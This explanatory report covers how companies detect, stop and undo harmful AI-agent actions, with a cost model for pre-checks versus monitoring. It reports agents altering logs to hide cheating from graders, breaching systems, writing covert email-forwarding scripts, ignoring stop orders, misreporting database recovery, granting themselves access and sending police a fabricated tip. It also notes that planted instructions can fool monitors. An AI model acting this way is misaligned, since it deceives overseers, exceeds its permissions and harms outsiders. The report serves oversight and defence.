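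Finally, a review can establish who was responsible. AISI found that in some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. The people who wrote those instructions bear some of the responsibility for what followed, but not all of it, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. In the billing example, a similar review would show whether the manager's request was too vague, whether someone had given the agent too much access, or whether the agent had ignored a clear limit.

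Such conclusions depend on records that the agent can't change. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automatic grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI has described an unusually thorough way of detecting harmful actions afterwards. According to AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, a model reads the full record of each agent session, including the messages, the tool calls with their results and the agent's *chain of thought* (the text a model writes while reasoning). The model checks whether the agent's actions matched what the user intended and whether any crossed OpenAI's security or compliance limits. It assigns a severity within 30 minutes of the session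 ending, and possible problems go to the safety and security teams.

The 30 minutes start when the session ends, so if an agent does something harmful at the beginning of a ten-hour session, the review may come more than ten hours later. Long sessions therefore need monitoring while they are running.

This monitoring missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI had focused it on staff's use of coding agents, and the attack came from research tests. The company has since begun extending it to training and testing, and aims to cover every case in which a model has tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

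The last rule changes what happens when people are unsure. On 27 June, the run continued even though responders had confirmed that its agents were scanning the network. Under the new rule, they would probably have had to pause it. A company could adopt the same rule for its own agents with little disruption if pausing one only delays minor tidying. It would need more accurate alerts for an agent that handles customers' payments.

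OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists the monitoring in layers:

- Activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal calculations.
- A model that reviews the agent's behaviour.
- An agent that investigates.
- A further automated investigation.
- A response by people.

With a layered design, a company can run a simple test on everything and investigate only a few cases in depth. This also means fewer false alerts reach a person, provided the early layers don't discard the harmful cases.

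OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company made this estimate itself, after studying the incident in detail. The estimate also assumes that the people paged would have made a better decision than those on call in June.

Monitoring that relies on the chain of thought may become less effective. Researchers worry that future models may no longer reason in ordinary language. Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, a company that tests AI systems for safety, told IT Brew that agents are becoming harder to monitor as models advance and networks of agents grow. He also warned that a monitor can become a target, since it reads whatever an agent has written. An instruction planted in a log could mislead the monitoring model just as it could mislead an agent.

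### Harmful scripts that the agent never ran

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts and sent no email, according to the Hindustan Times.

*OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie* (Schock, 2026), a German article that discloses the use of AI in its production, gives more detail. The agent was an internal research model in training, assigned to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, the system replaced the conversation with a summary to save space. The agent then began looking for a script about vehicle costs, which the user had never mentioned. When it found none, it proposed a helper program that would add an email recipient nobody had asked for, and in its reasoning, it called that recipient an "attacker".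 It continued even after seeing the real task again.

OpenAI suspects that the harmful behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection, but says it is uncertain.

In this case, no email left the system, so an investigator would have found nothing wrong in the mail server's log, and a pre-action check on sending email would have had nothing to stop. The evidence was in the scripts and the agent's reasoning, so finding it required reviewing the session. Finding such cases early lets a company correct the model or add a rule before another agent runs a similar script.

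The disclosure is part of a series that OpenAI began in September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses such behaviour, and came with six reports on cases from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary and OpenAI selects the cases, so the number of reports can't be used to estimate how often its agents misbehave.

### Record-keeping and monitoring under the EU AI Act

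Two articles of the European Union's AI Act will require some of this work for high-risk systems, starting on the same dates as the Act's human oversight duties.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially. They must also support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.

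The article specifies what logs must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't expressly require other systems to log the text of a user's request or the documents an agent read, so a provider could argue that a log without them is adequate.

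Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend its use. After identifying a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

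Deployers must also keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is long enough to investigate a loss noticed after nine days, or after twelve weeks as in the Medicare case, but it might not be enough if a program that runs once a year fails eleven months after the deletion. The duty covers only logs the deployer controls, so a company whose supplier runs the agent should agree in the contract who keeps the logs and for how long.

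Neither article sets a deadline for discovering a harmful action. The duty to report a serious incident begins when the deployer identifies it, so a deployer that takes eleven weeks to notice an incident can still report it on time.

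## Can a harmful action be halted midway or undone?

A company can usually halt an AI agent if the method doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Whether it can undo an action depends on the kind of effect the action had and on what the company prepared beforehand. It may need to do both, for example when an agent has deleted one repository and is still deleting others.

### Four responses and what each leaves

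Suppose someone notices the loss of the billing repository while the tidying agent is still working. By then, the agent has sent half of its list to a second agent. It has also asked an outside supplier to cancel the company's subscription to a testing service that looked unused. The company has four possible responses:

| Response | What it does | What it can leave running or unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
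| Tell the agent to stop | Adds a message to the text the model receives | The agent itself, if the model carries on |
| End its process | Shuts down the harness, so the model can make no more tool calls | The second agent, jobs scheduled for later, and working credentials |
| Revoke its credentials | Makes connected systems refuse its calls | Work under other credentials, including the second agent's |
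| Reverse its effects | Restores what the agent changed, or makes up for it | The agent, if it is still running, and any effects that nobody has found |

Suppose a supplier has accepted a request from a company's two AI agents to cancel a subscription. The cancellation will go ahead even if the company ends both agents and revokes all their credentials, so someone has to contact the supplier to stop it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) compares agents with escalators, process plants and railways, and argues that agents are the hardest to stop. Many parties control different parts of what an agent does, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

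### Telling the agent to stop

The Meta researcher whose agent began deleting her email repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued. According to Huang, the deletions ended only when she terminated the process by hand. Huang doesn't explain whether the model read her messages and carried on or never received them.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether agents stop when they are told partway through a task that it has been halted. The agents had to check a server's disk space, memory and load and then write a summary. After the first or second command, they received a notice that the operator had halted the operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried on in all 40 runs, issuing about 2.5 more commands per run on average. In the 20 runs where the notice appeared in a command's output, the agents never mentioned it. In the 20 where it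 arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the task.

Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs on the same set-up, so the result depends heavily on the model. All three models are now old, and current ones may do better. The task was also harmless, which gave the agents little reason to treat the notice as urgent. An agent that ignores a stop notice in a command's output may be working as intended, because an attacker could also plant such a notice.

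Munirathinam then added a program to the harness that ended the run as soon as the notice appeared. It worked in all 120 runs with six models, while only 23% of runs stopped when the model was left to decide. Such a program is almost bound to work, since it doesn't depend on the model's decision. But the test used simulated tools and one agent at a time, so it doesn't show whether the program would also stop work that an agent had passed to another agent.

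### Ending the process and revoking access

Ending a process can leave a job half done. Stopping the tidying agent between two deletions does no further harm, but stopping an agent that is moving customer records between databases could leave some records in both. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". Perez objects that laws of this kind rarely specify who may stop a system, when, or what counts as safe.

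Revoking credentials works even if the company can't reach the process, for example because the agent runs on a supplier's computers. But the agent may have several credentials, or may have found more, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A system that checks permissions only when a session starts may also let that session continue after the credentials have been revoked.

Shared accounts also make revocation harder, because revoking one cuts off every harmless program that uses it, and staff who know this may hesitate. The company also has to find the second agent before it can revoke that agent's access. Gravitee found that nearly all organisations run chains of agents, but only 27% define who is accountable across a chain.

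Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop agents and the legal authority to stop economic and informational harm. The incidents cover all kinds of AI, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to how often companies fail to stop an agent.

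### The stand-down drill

Homeland Security Newswire proposes that organisations use a *stand-down drill* to test whether they can halt agents. They tell an agent to stand down, then check that it has stopped acting and can no longer access systems. They should run the drill with agents working as a team, since tests of single agents can miss what several accomplish together. Agents should have no system access until they pass.

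The drill sets a stricter standard than the article's call for agents that "obey an order to stop". An agent fails the drill if its credentials still work, even if it agrees to stop. The stricter standard is right because, in Munirathinam's results, agents acknowledged the order and kept going.

The agents need some access for the drill to test anything, so a company would have to run it on test systems. It could have the tidying agent and the second agent delete forty empty repositories, and give the order to stop after the tenth deletion. It would then count any later deletions using the hosting service's log rather than the agents' reports, and try each credential to confirm it no longer works. The company should repeat the drill whenever it changes the model.

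### How quickly organisations can halt an agent

Only 17.5% of respondents to Salt Security's survey can automatically stop an agent that starts behaving unexpectedly in production, ITPro reports. Most can intervene only by hand or by taking the application offline, which also interrupts its other users. Salt Security also describes a case involving the AI agent Manus in which a guardrail detected an attack but did not stop it.

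Two surveys on how quickly organisations can revoke a rogue agent's access got very different answers. Gravitee found that 6% of organisations can do it within an hour. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed 306 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Of these, 26% said they can do it within minutes, 55% said within hours, and 5% said they can't identify or stop a rogue agent at all.

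Anyone who can revoke access within minutes can also do it within an hour, so Okta's figure is more than four times Gravitee's. With 306 and 900 respondents, chance alone would not produce such a gap. The dates don't explain it either, since the surveys were only four months apart and there is no obvious reason for the ability to revoke access to fall so far over one summer.

The two surveys cover different countries, but the difference may be too small to matter. In each survey, a third of the respondents work in Britain. The rest of Gravitee's respondents work in the United States, while the rest of Okta's are spread over five countries, with the largest group in Japan.

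Respondents' experience may explain more. Okta's respondents lead information security or oversee the response to incidents, so they were rating their own work, and some may have been guessing. Of Gravitee's senior technology leaders, 58% have had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, so at least 52% (58 − 6) have had to revoke access and still can't do it within an hour.

The surveys may also have measured different things. Disabling one known account takes a minute or two, but finding the right agent and all of its credentials can take all day, and respondents may have started timing at different points. If Gravitee offered "within minutes" and "within an hour" as separate answers, the 6% would exclude the fastest organisations, though nothing in its release suggests that it did.

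EMA found that 32% of organisations can detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, which is much closer to Okta's figure. About a quarter of organisations can probably cut off a known agent quickly. The share that can quickly cut off an agent they first have to identify may well be nearer to Gravitee's 6%.

Okta concludes that organisations with mature controls contain agents faster, since 50% of those that rate themselves "advanced" can revoke access within minutes. This is partly circular, because Okta defines "advanced" as having automated, real-time access controls. More surprisingly, the other half of this group can't revoke access that quickly.

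### Which effects can be undone

Some effects are *reversible*, such as the deletion of a file that has a backup. Others are *repairable with effort*, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, which the company may recover, but only after correspondence, delay and perhaps a fee. Disclosing a secret is *irreversible*. The company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make people forget a customer's medical history once they have read it.

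Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide agents' actions more finely, into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover, and irreversible. An action is restorable only if it meets three conditions:

- Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can put that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

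Deleting the billing repository would meet the first condition only if the backup included the two engineers' side branches. If the company had to ask the hosting service to restore the repository, the deletion would not meet the second condition.

Whether an action can be undone can depend on small details. Waghmare and Sufi had a browser close and reopen a tab containing an unsaved draft. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line run by a language model, notes that some outside services allow an action to be undone only within a time limit, and others reverse the action but not the payment.

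Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can reach through MCP. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible and 31 (15%) restorable. They drafted these labels with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, he agreed with 75 of 148 labels and rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the draft labels had. The true share of restorable tools may therefore be lower, although the classification counts doubtful cases as irreversible by design.

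### Acting first and undoing later

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for letting agents act first and correcting mistakes afterwards. At the time, people normally checked a model's proposed code or action before running it. Patil and colleagues argued that code is hard to judge by reading it and that its results are much easier to judge. They called checking the results after the code has run *post-facto validation*.

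Their approach needs an undo function wherever one is possible. For example, the software that runs the agent can save a copy of each email before deleting it, which would have protected the Meta researcher. For irreversible actions, they proposed *damage confinement*, which limits the agent's access so that the user can accept the worst result. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account.

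The argument depends on someone checking the result and recognising a mistake in time. The tidying session left a shorter list of repositories, which looked right for nine days. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can come late, when other work may already depend on the mistake.

Ways to undo an agent's actions are still rare in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and stored state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works. Some of these only correct facts that the agent has stored or undo a half-finished task. Mechanisms that reverse an outside effect, such as a payment, are even rarer.

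### Snapshots

The simplest way to prepare for rollback is to take a *snapshot*, a copy of a system's state that a company can restore later. But restoring it also removes every change other people have made since the snapshot was taken.

Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edits to text files. In each of eight cases, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited it further. Restoring the original file erased the colleague's work every time. A second method compared the original, the agent's version and the current file. It removed only the agent's edit in the four cases where the colleague had changed a different paragraph. In the other four, where both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

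The same thing happened in a database. Removing a table that the agent had created also erased a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so comparing the two would have shown a perfect recovery. In the billing example, the company should restore only the one repository, because returning its whole code store to the night before the deletion would erase nine days of everyone's work.

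If an agent continues after a rollback, its conversation history may describe files that no longer exist. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores the agent's context along with its environment. It also keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent can use what it learned from them.

### Delayed commitment

A system can also hold back an agent's changes until they have been checked together. Caper and YoloFS do this for files. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends it to emails and other messages. The agent works on a shadow copy of the files, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. At the end of the task, Cordon checks all the changes and messages, including which data each one came from. It then either applies all the changes and sends all the messages, or discards everything.

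In one example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the team. Every step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon can trace the summary back to the logs before the message is sent.

Chen and colleagues wrote 45 tasks with risks of this kind. Cordon caught the harmful effect before it happened in all 45, while a set of existing types of defence did so in 14. Because the researchers designed the tasks themselves, this result is weak evidence that Cordon would catch harm they didn't think of. Agents solved about as many ordinary tasks with Cordon as without it. When people approved every held action in the risky tasks, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

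Cordon also undid bad changes more completely than Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code. In 15 trials, Chen and colleagues let an agent make a bad change, rolled it back and checked whether work could resume. Work could resume in all 15 trials with Cordon, but in none with Git's ordinary restore command, which left a median of 73 differences behind. When they added a clean-up command to Git, work could resume in 12 trials. Changed file permissions caused the other three failures.

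Holding an email in an outbox doesn't help if the agent needs a reply before it can continue. Cordon can't recall a message after releasing it. If a crash interrupts a command, Cordon leaves the case to a person because it can't prove how much of the command ran.

### Compensating actions

When a company can't restore the earlier state, it may be able to take a *compensating action*, a further action that makes up for the effect, such as cancelling a booking. The method comes from 1980s database research on splitting long jobs into small steps, each with an action to undo it.

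*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies compensation to agents. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel but then fails to get a car, which the trip requires. RAC has a log of every call and a list that pairs each action with one that undoes it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". It first retries the failed step and looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order, using details from the log such as the booking reference. The order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If an agent opened a customer account and placed an order through it, closing the account first could make the order impossible to cancel.

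Earlier systems left more of this to a language model, which can invent a wrong step. Perera and colleagues report that on complex tasks, RAC was 1.5 to 8 times better than those systems in time and the amount of text processed. These figures measure how efficiently the systems recovered, not how much harm remained afterwards.

If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This default is risky, and Perera and colleagues acknowledge that it is a simplification. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unknown tool as irreversible, which is safer. RAC also starts only when a call fails or a user-written check finds an error. The deletion of the billing repository succeeded, so RAC would not have started without a check that detected the mistake.

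*POLAR* (2026) criticises several such systems because people can inspect the recovery steps only after the agent has acted. POLAR works out the reversing steps before the agent acts, so it can refuse any action that has no such steps.

If neither restoring nor compensating is possible, organisations have to aim for less. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines recovery as moving from a harmful state to a safe one in which the harm has been repaired as far as possible. After a password leaks, that could mean replacing it and checking who has used it.

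### The agent's word on recovery

Had the investor relied on the Replit agent's wrong answer about recovery, he might have given up on records that still existed.

A model's answer about whether a database can be recovered should not count as evidence, because recovery depends on backups that the model may have no information about. Whoever runs the backup system is the right person to ask, and the best test is to restore the data into a separate copy, so that a failed attempt doesn't damage what is left. Restoring the deleted records would also not have removed the fake user records that Replit's agent had created.

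### How many organisations can undo an agent's actions

Rubrik's research unit surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and 88% said they can't roll back agents' actions without disrupting their systems, ITWeb reports. Rubrik sells software for undoing agents' mistakes. The 88% would include a company that can roll back an agent's actions, but only by closing its order system for an hour to restore a database.

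*AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (Economist Enterprise, 2026) reports a survey, also supported by Rubrik, that covered only large companies using agents. It found that 30% have robust, fully tested rollback. This is compatible with the 88%, because a company can test rollback thoroughly and still have to interrupt its work to use it. Of the companies surveyed, 95% have targets for how quickly they should recover, but almost half of those targets are informal or loosely defined.

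In the same survey, 43% said their recovery processes don't cover all agents or types of incident. A company can narrow that gap without listing every agent. For example, if its hosting service keeps deleted repositories for 90 days, the company can recover one even if nobody knew about the agent that deleted it.

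## Which actions should be checked before, and which after?

A company should check an agent's action beforehand if the harm would be large and hard to undo. If the company can reliably reverse the action at low cost, it can detect and repair any harm afterwards. Permanent deletions, payments to new recipients and changes to permissions therefore need a check beforehand, while an agent can usually edit records freely if the system keeps the old versions. Some actions need neither, because the company can remove the agent's ability to perform them.

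### Check first, undo later or narrow the access

In a report for Cequence Security, which sells agent security, EMA recommends checking actions before they happen. It wants companies to define what an agent may do in each task and enforce those limits when the agent acts. The report's author, Christopher Steffen, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch, places the problem "between what's written down and what's enforced". The FedScoop opinion article *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* argues that "visibility alone does not control behavior". Only a check beforehand can prevent harm entirely, and an agent can make hundreds of calls before anyone reads an alert.

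The main objection to checking actions beforehand is that it delays harmless actions, and most of the actions it blocks may be harmless too. Supporters of checking usually limit it to "consequential" actions, but the company then has to decide which actions those are, which requires estimating how much damage each could do.

The case for letting agents act and undoing their mistakes comes mainly from Patil and colleagues, who argued in their research on GoEX that people can judge a result more easily than a proposed action. Nearly all actions are harmless, so letting them all proceed also avoids much delay. Rubrik sells software for undoing agents' mistakes, though this doesn't mean it supports letting agents act unchecked. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", but it wants reversibility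 in addition to approval and live monitoring. Relying on undo alone fails if nobody notices the mistake in time or if its effect is irreversible.

Illumio and 1Password favour restricting what agents can access. Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to each other, and 1Password sells tools for managing passwords and other credentials. Nancy Wang, 1Password's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that tightly limited agents "simply cannot access what they were never granted". The usual way to do this is with an allow-list of the systems, data and actions that an agent may use. Because software outside the agent enforces the list, it still works when the model misreads a request or follows a planted instruction.

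Most respondents to Illumio's survey agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. But only a quarter named defining an agent's permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. Some of the others may also define permitted actions, since respondents could name only two controls. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio says it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that companies plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". He advises companies to start with an agent that can reach data they must not lose, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and limit it to those, Help Net Security reports.

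Narrow access can't prevent every mistake, because an agent can misuse a permission it needs. The tidying agent needs permission to remove old repositories, and that permission also lets it remove the billing repository. But narrow access can prevent mistakes that depend on access the agent never needed. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of a procurement agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one of them to request a quote. Without access to email, it couldn't have sent the request.

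Wang's claim also depends on an agent being unable to find a way around its limits, but OpenAI's agents found one in July. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two American security agencies advised organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Their advice is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but an office agent could also use a forgotten administrator's key.

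### The cost of one action

A company can compare checking and undoing by estimating the average cost of each for a single action:

Cost of checking before = k + f·b + h·m·L

Cost of detecting and repairing after = w + h·(r·R + (1 − r)·L)

The symbols mean:

- k is the cost of running the check once.
- f is the false-block rate, and b is the cost of a false block.
- h is the chance that the action is harmful.
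- m is the share of harmful actions that the check misses.
- L is the loss if the harm stands.
- w is the cost of monitoring one action.
- r is the share of harmful actions that the company reverses in time, and R is the cost of repairing one.

The table compares a permanent deletion with an edit to a record whose earlier version the system keeps. All the figures are invented. Suppose one action in 20,000 is harmful, as at the company with 10 harmful actions among 200,000 a day. Checking costs $0.01 per action and monitoring costs $0.005. The check misses 20% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones, and each wrongful block costs $5.

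| | Permanent deletion | Record edit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm stands | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Share reversed in time | None | 95%, at $50 each |
| **Checking before** | | |
| Running the check | $0.010 | $0.010 |
| False blocks | $0.025 | $0.025 |
| Missed harm | $0.500 | $0.020 |
| Total | $0.535 | $0.055 |
| **Detecting and repairing after** | | |
| Monitoring | $0.005 | $0.005 |
| Repairs | None | $0.002 |
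| Harm not reversed | $2.500 | $0.005 |
| Total | $2.505 | $0.012 |

The deletion costs about $0.54 with a check and $2.51 with monitoring. The edit costs about $0.055 with a check and $0.012 with monitoring, so the check is cheaper only for the deletion. With no control, the average cost would be $2.50 for the deletion and $0.10 for the edit. Monitoring permanent deletions is therefore slightly worse than doing nothing in this model, because the company pays to learn about losses it can't repair.

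### What would change the answer

For the deletion, monitoring becomes cheaper than checking if any one of these is true and the other figures stay the same:

- The loss is below $750.
- Fewer than one deletion in about 1.3 million is harmful.
- A false block costs more than $399, perhaps because it stalls a large job overnight.
- The company can restore at least 79% of harmful deletions in time, at $50 each.

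Of the factors that determine when to check an action, the company has the most control over whether the action can be undone. For example, if a hosting service keeps deleted repositories for 90 days, many deletions that would otherwise be permanent can be reversed.

The answer also changes if a person checks every deletion. If the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, a three-minute review costs $3. That is more than the $2.50 of harm expected from the average deletion, so the review loses money even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. A reviewer who refuses 13.6% of dangerous requests, like the testers in Anthropic's study, prevents about $0.34 of expected harm per review, which pays for about 20 seconds of their time.

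Human review makes more sense for deletions that an automatic check has already held. About one in 126 of those would be harmful, so the expected loss per request is almost $400, which easily justifies a three-minute review.

For the record edit, monitoring remains cheaper than the check even if the loss is larger or harm is more likely. A harmful edit costs $147.50 on average if the company relies on repair, but $400 if it relies on a check that misses 20% of harm. Even a check that missed nothing would cost $0.035 per edit, nearly three times as much as monitoring and repair. The check becomes cheaper only if the company reverses fewer than 51% of harmful edits in time, or if each repair costs more than about $950. The company therefore most needs to test its estimate that 95% of harmful edits are reversed in time. It can do this by planting wrong edits and counting how many its staff find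 and reverse.

### Using both, or removing the permission

If the company uses a check and also monitors what gets past it, the cost is:

Cost of both = k + f·b + w + h·m·(r·R + (1 − r)·L)

For the permanent deletion, using both a check and monitoring costs 54 cents, half a cent more than the check alone, because monitoring can't recover the deleted data. In practice, monitoring might still reveal the first wrong deletion in time for someone to stop the agent before the next. For the record edit, using both costs about 4.1 cents. Adding a check to the monitoring costs 3.5 cents per edit and prevents only 0.6 cents of expected harm.

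A more dangerous agent can justify adding a check before it acts, but not replacing monitoring with that check. With these figures, the check is worth adding when more than about one edit in 3,400 is harmful.

Using both methods is most valuable when each catches much of the harm the other would miss. Suppose the hosting service keeps deleted repositories, and the company recovers 90% of the wrongly deleted ones in time, at $50 each. A deletion then costs an average of $0.54 with only a check, $0.26 with only monitoring and recovery, and $0.09 with both.

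The company could also remove the agent's permission to delete, but it would then lose the benefits of automatic deletion. For example, a person would have to spend time deleting repositories from the agent's list. If deletions are permanent, allowing them with a check costs $0.54 each, so the permission is worth keeping only if each automatic deletion saves more than about half a minute of a person's time. For many agents that occasionally delete something, it would not be worth keeping.

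### Where the model fails

Nobody knows the chance of harm precisely. If a company has observed 20,000 deletions without any harm, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 6,700 is harmful. To show that harm is rare enough for monitoring permanent deletions to be cheaper than checking them beforehand, it would need to observe about four million without harm, and be sure that it would have noticed any harm. A new model or a new kind of attack could also make the old estimate useless.

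The company can often decide without knowing exactly how often an action is harmful. In the deletion example, checking is cheaper whether one deletion in a thousand is harmful or one in a million. If the cheaper option differs across the plausible rates, the company should choose the control that limits the worst outcome.

Averages also don't show how large the worst loss could be. A $5 million loss with a chance of one in two million adds $2.50 to the average cost of an action, the same as the $50,000 loss in the example. A small company might not survive the larger loss, so it should be willing to pay more to prevent it than the model's averages would justify.

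The formula for using both methods assumes that they fail independently. But harm that a check misses because it looks ordinary may also be missed by the people who review the records, as with the billing repository. Suppose again that the company can recover 90% of wrongly deleted repositories, but that the other 10% are all among the deletions the check misses. Using both methods then costs $0.29 per deletion instead of $0.09. That is more than the $0.26 for monitoring and recovery alone, because the check mostly blocks deletions that the company would have reversed anyway. An outage or a stolen credential could also disable both methods at once.

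Estimating the loss from each action separately also misses harm that comes from a combination of actions, such as the three calls that leak a customer list. If an agent can both read sensitive data and send or share it, the company should estimate the loss from a whole session.

Finally, the model counts only losses that the company bears. In an August notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an ABC News report about an AI assistant that someone used to book gym classes. Without approval, the assistant changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The user may have lost nothing, in which case a model that counts only the user's losses would recommend no control.

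Harm to outsiders is common in the training and testing incidents that AI companies have disclosed. Four companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. He estimates that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. In one, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip, and this went undetected for 72 days.

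A company can add outsiders' losses to L, but it may know little about those losses. It also can't assume that outsiders will notice the harm, work out that an agent caused it and ask the company to repair it. Actions that affect outsiders are therefore worth checking beforehand, even when the company's own expected loss is small.

### Default controls for common actions

The defaults below are starting points for an ordinary office agent. A company should change them if its own losses or means of recovery differ.

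| Action | Default control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Limit access to what the task needs and log it, without judging each read. Keep passwords and keys out of reach. | Reading changes nothing by itself, and agents read too often for a careful check each time. Narrow access limits what they can leak. |
| Editing | Allow it if the system keeps old versions, then monitor. Check bulk edits first. | The company can usually reverse a single edit cheaply, but a bulk edit can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. |
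| Deleting, with recovery | Allow it within a limit per session, keep the deleted item for a fixed period and tell its owner. | The owner is the person most likely to notice a mistake, and the limit keeps the number of repairs manageable. |
| Deleting permanently | Remove the permission, or hold the action for a person who can see who uses the item. | The loss may be large, and detecting it later doesn't bring the item back. |
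| Paying | Allow small payments to known recipients under fixed rules. Hold new recipients and large amounts for a person. | Recovering a payment takes effort and may fail, while the amount and recipient are easy to check beforehand. |
| Sending data out | Allow approved destinations only and check the content. Hold sensitive data for a person. | The company can't make a recipient forget what they have read, and the harm may fall on outsiders. |
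| Changing permissions | Let the agent request a change but not make it. Require a person's approval. | One change can enlarge the harm that every later action can do. |

You can't always tell from a tool's name which row applies. Changing a supplier's bank details changes where the next payment goes, so the company should treat the edit like a payment to a new recipient. The same agent may also need several of these controls. Wang recommends sorting agents into risk levels, with stronger review for those that can reach sensitive data or production systems. That is a sensible way to decide which agents to test most, but it is too coarse for deciding which calls to hold, because even a high-risk agent spends much of its time reading.

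Permissions have a strict default partly because an agent may readily try to grant them itself. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an office assistant whose job was to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant then tried to grant the access itself instead of filing a request.

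The article's remedy combines narrow access with approval. The system first works out which dashboard the employee means and checks whether she may request access to it. It then shows her exactly what the agent will submit. Her confirmation covers a single request for viewing access, limited to one agent, one account and one dashboard. It expires if the agent doesn't use it, and a different dashboard or level of access needs a new confirmation. For riskier requests, she has to confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or face check, because an agent that controls her screen might otherwise click the approval button itself.

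### How official guidance compares

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying agents' actions by "potential impact, likelihood and reversibility". These correspond to L, h and r in the cost model. The guidance doesn't give thresholds or account for the cost of checks and false blocks, so a company still has to decide how likely or severe a harm must be before it holds an action.

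The guidance names some actions that need a person's approval: system resets, *network egress* (connections or data leaving the organisation's network) and the deletion of critical records. It also recommends holding requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The guidance suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by both several agents and a person for those with high stakes. However, agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, so their agreement may be worth less than it seems.

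The guidance is stricter than the table in two ways. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so a company that followed it closely would not let an agent pay suppliers or send out customer data, even with approval. It also recommends a fresh authorisation check on every request, including edits that the table leaves to monitoring. The cost model supports this when checks are very cheap. A fixed rule that caught 30% of harmful record edits and blocked no harmless ones would prevent about 0.2 cents of expected harm per edit beyond what monitoring prevents, and such a rule costs far less than that to run.

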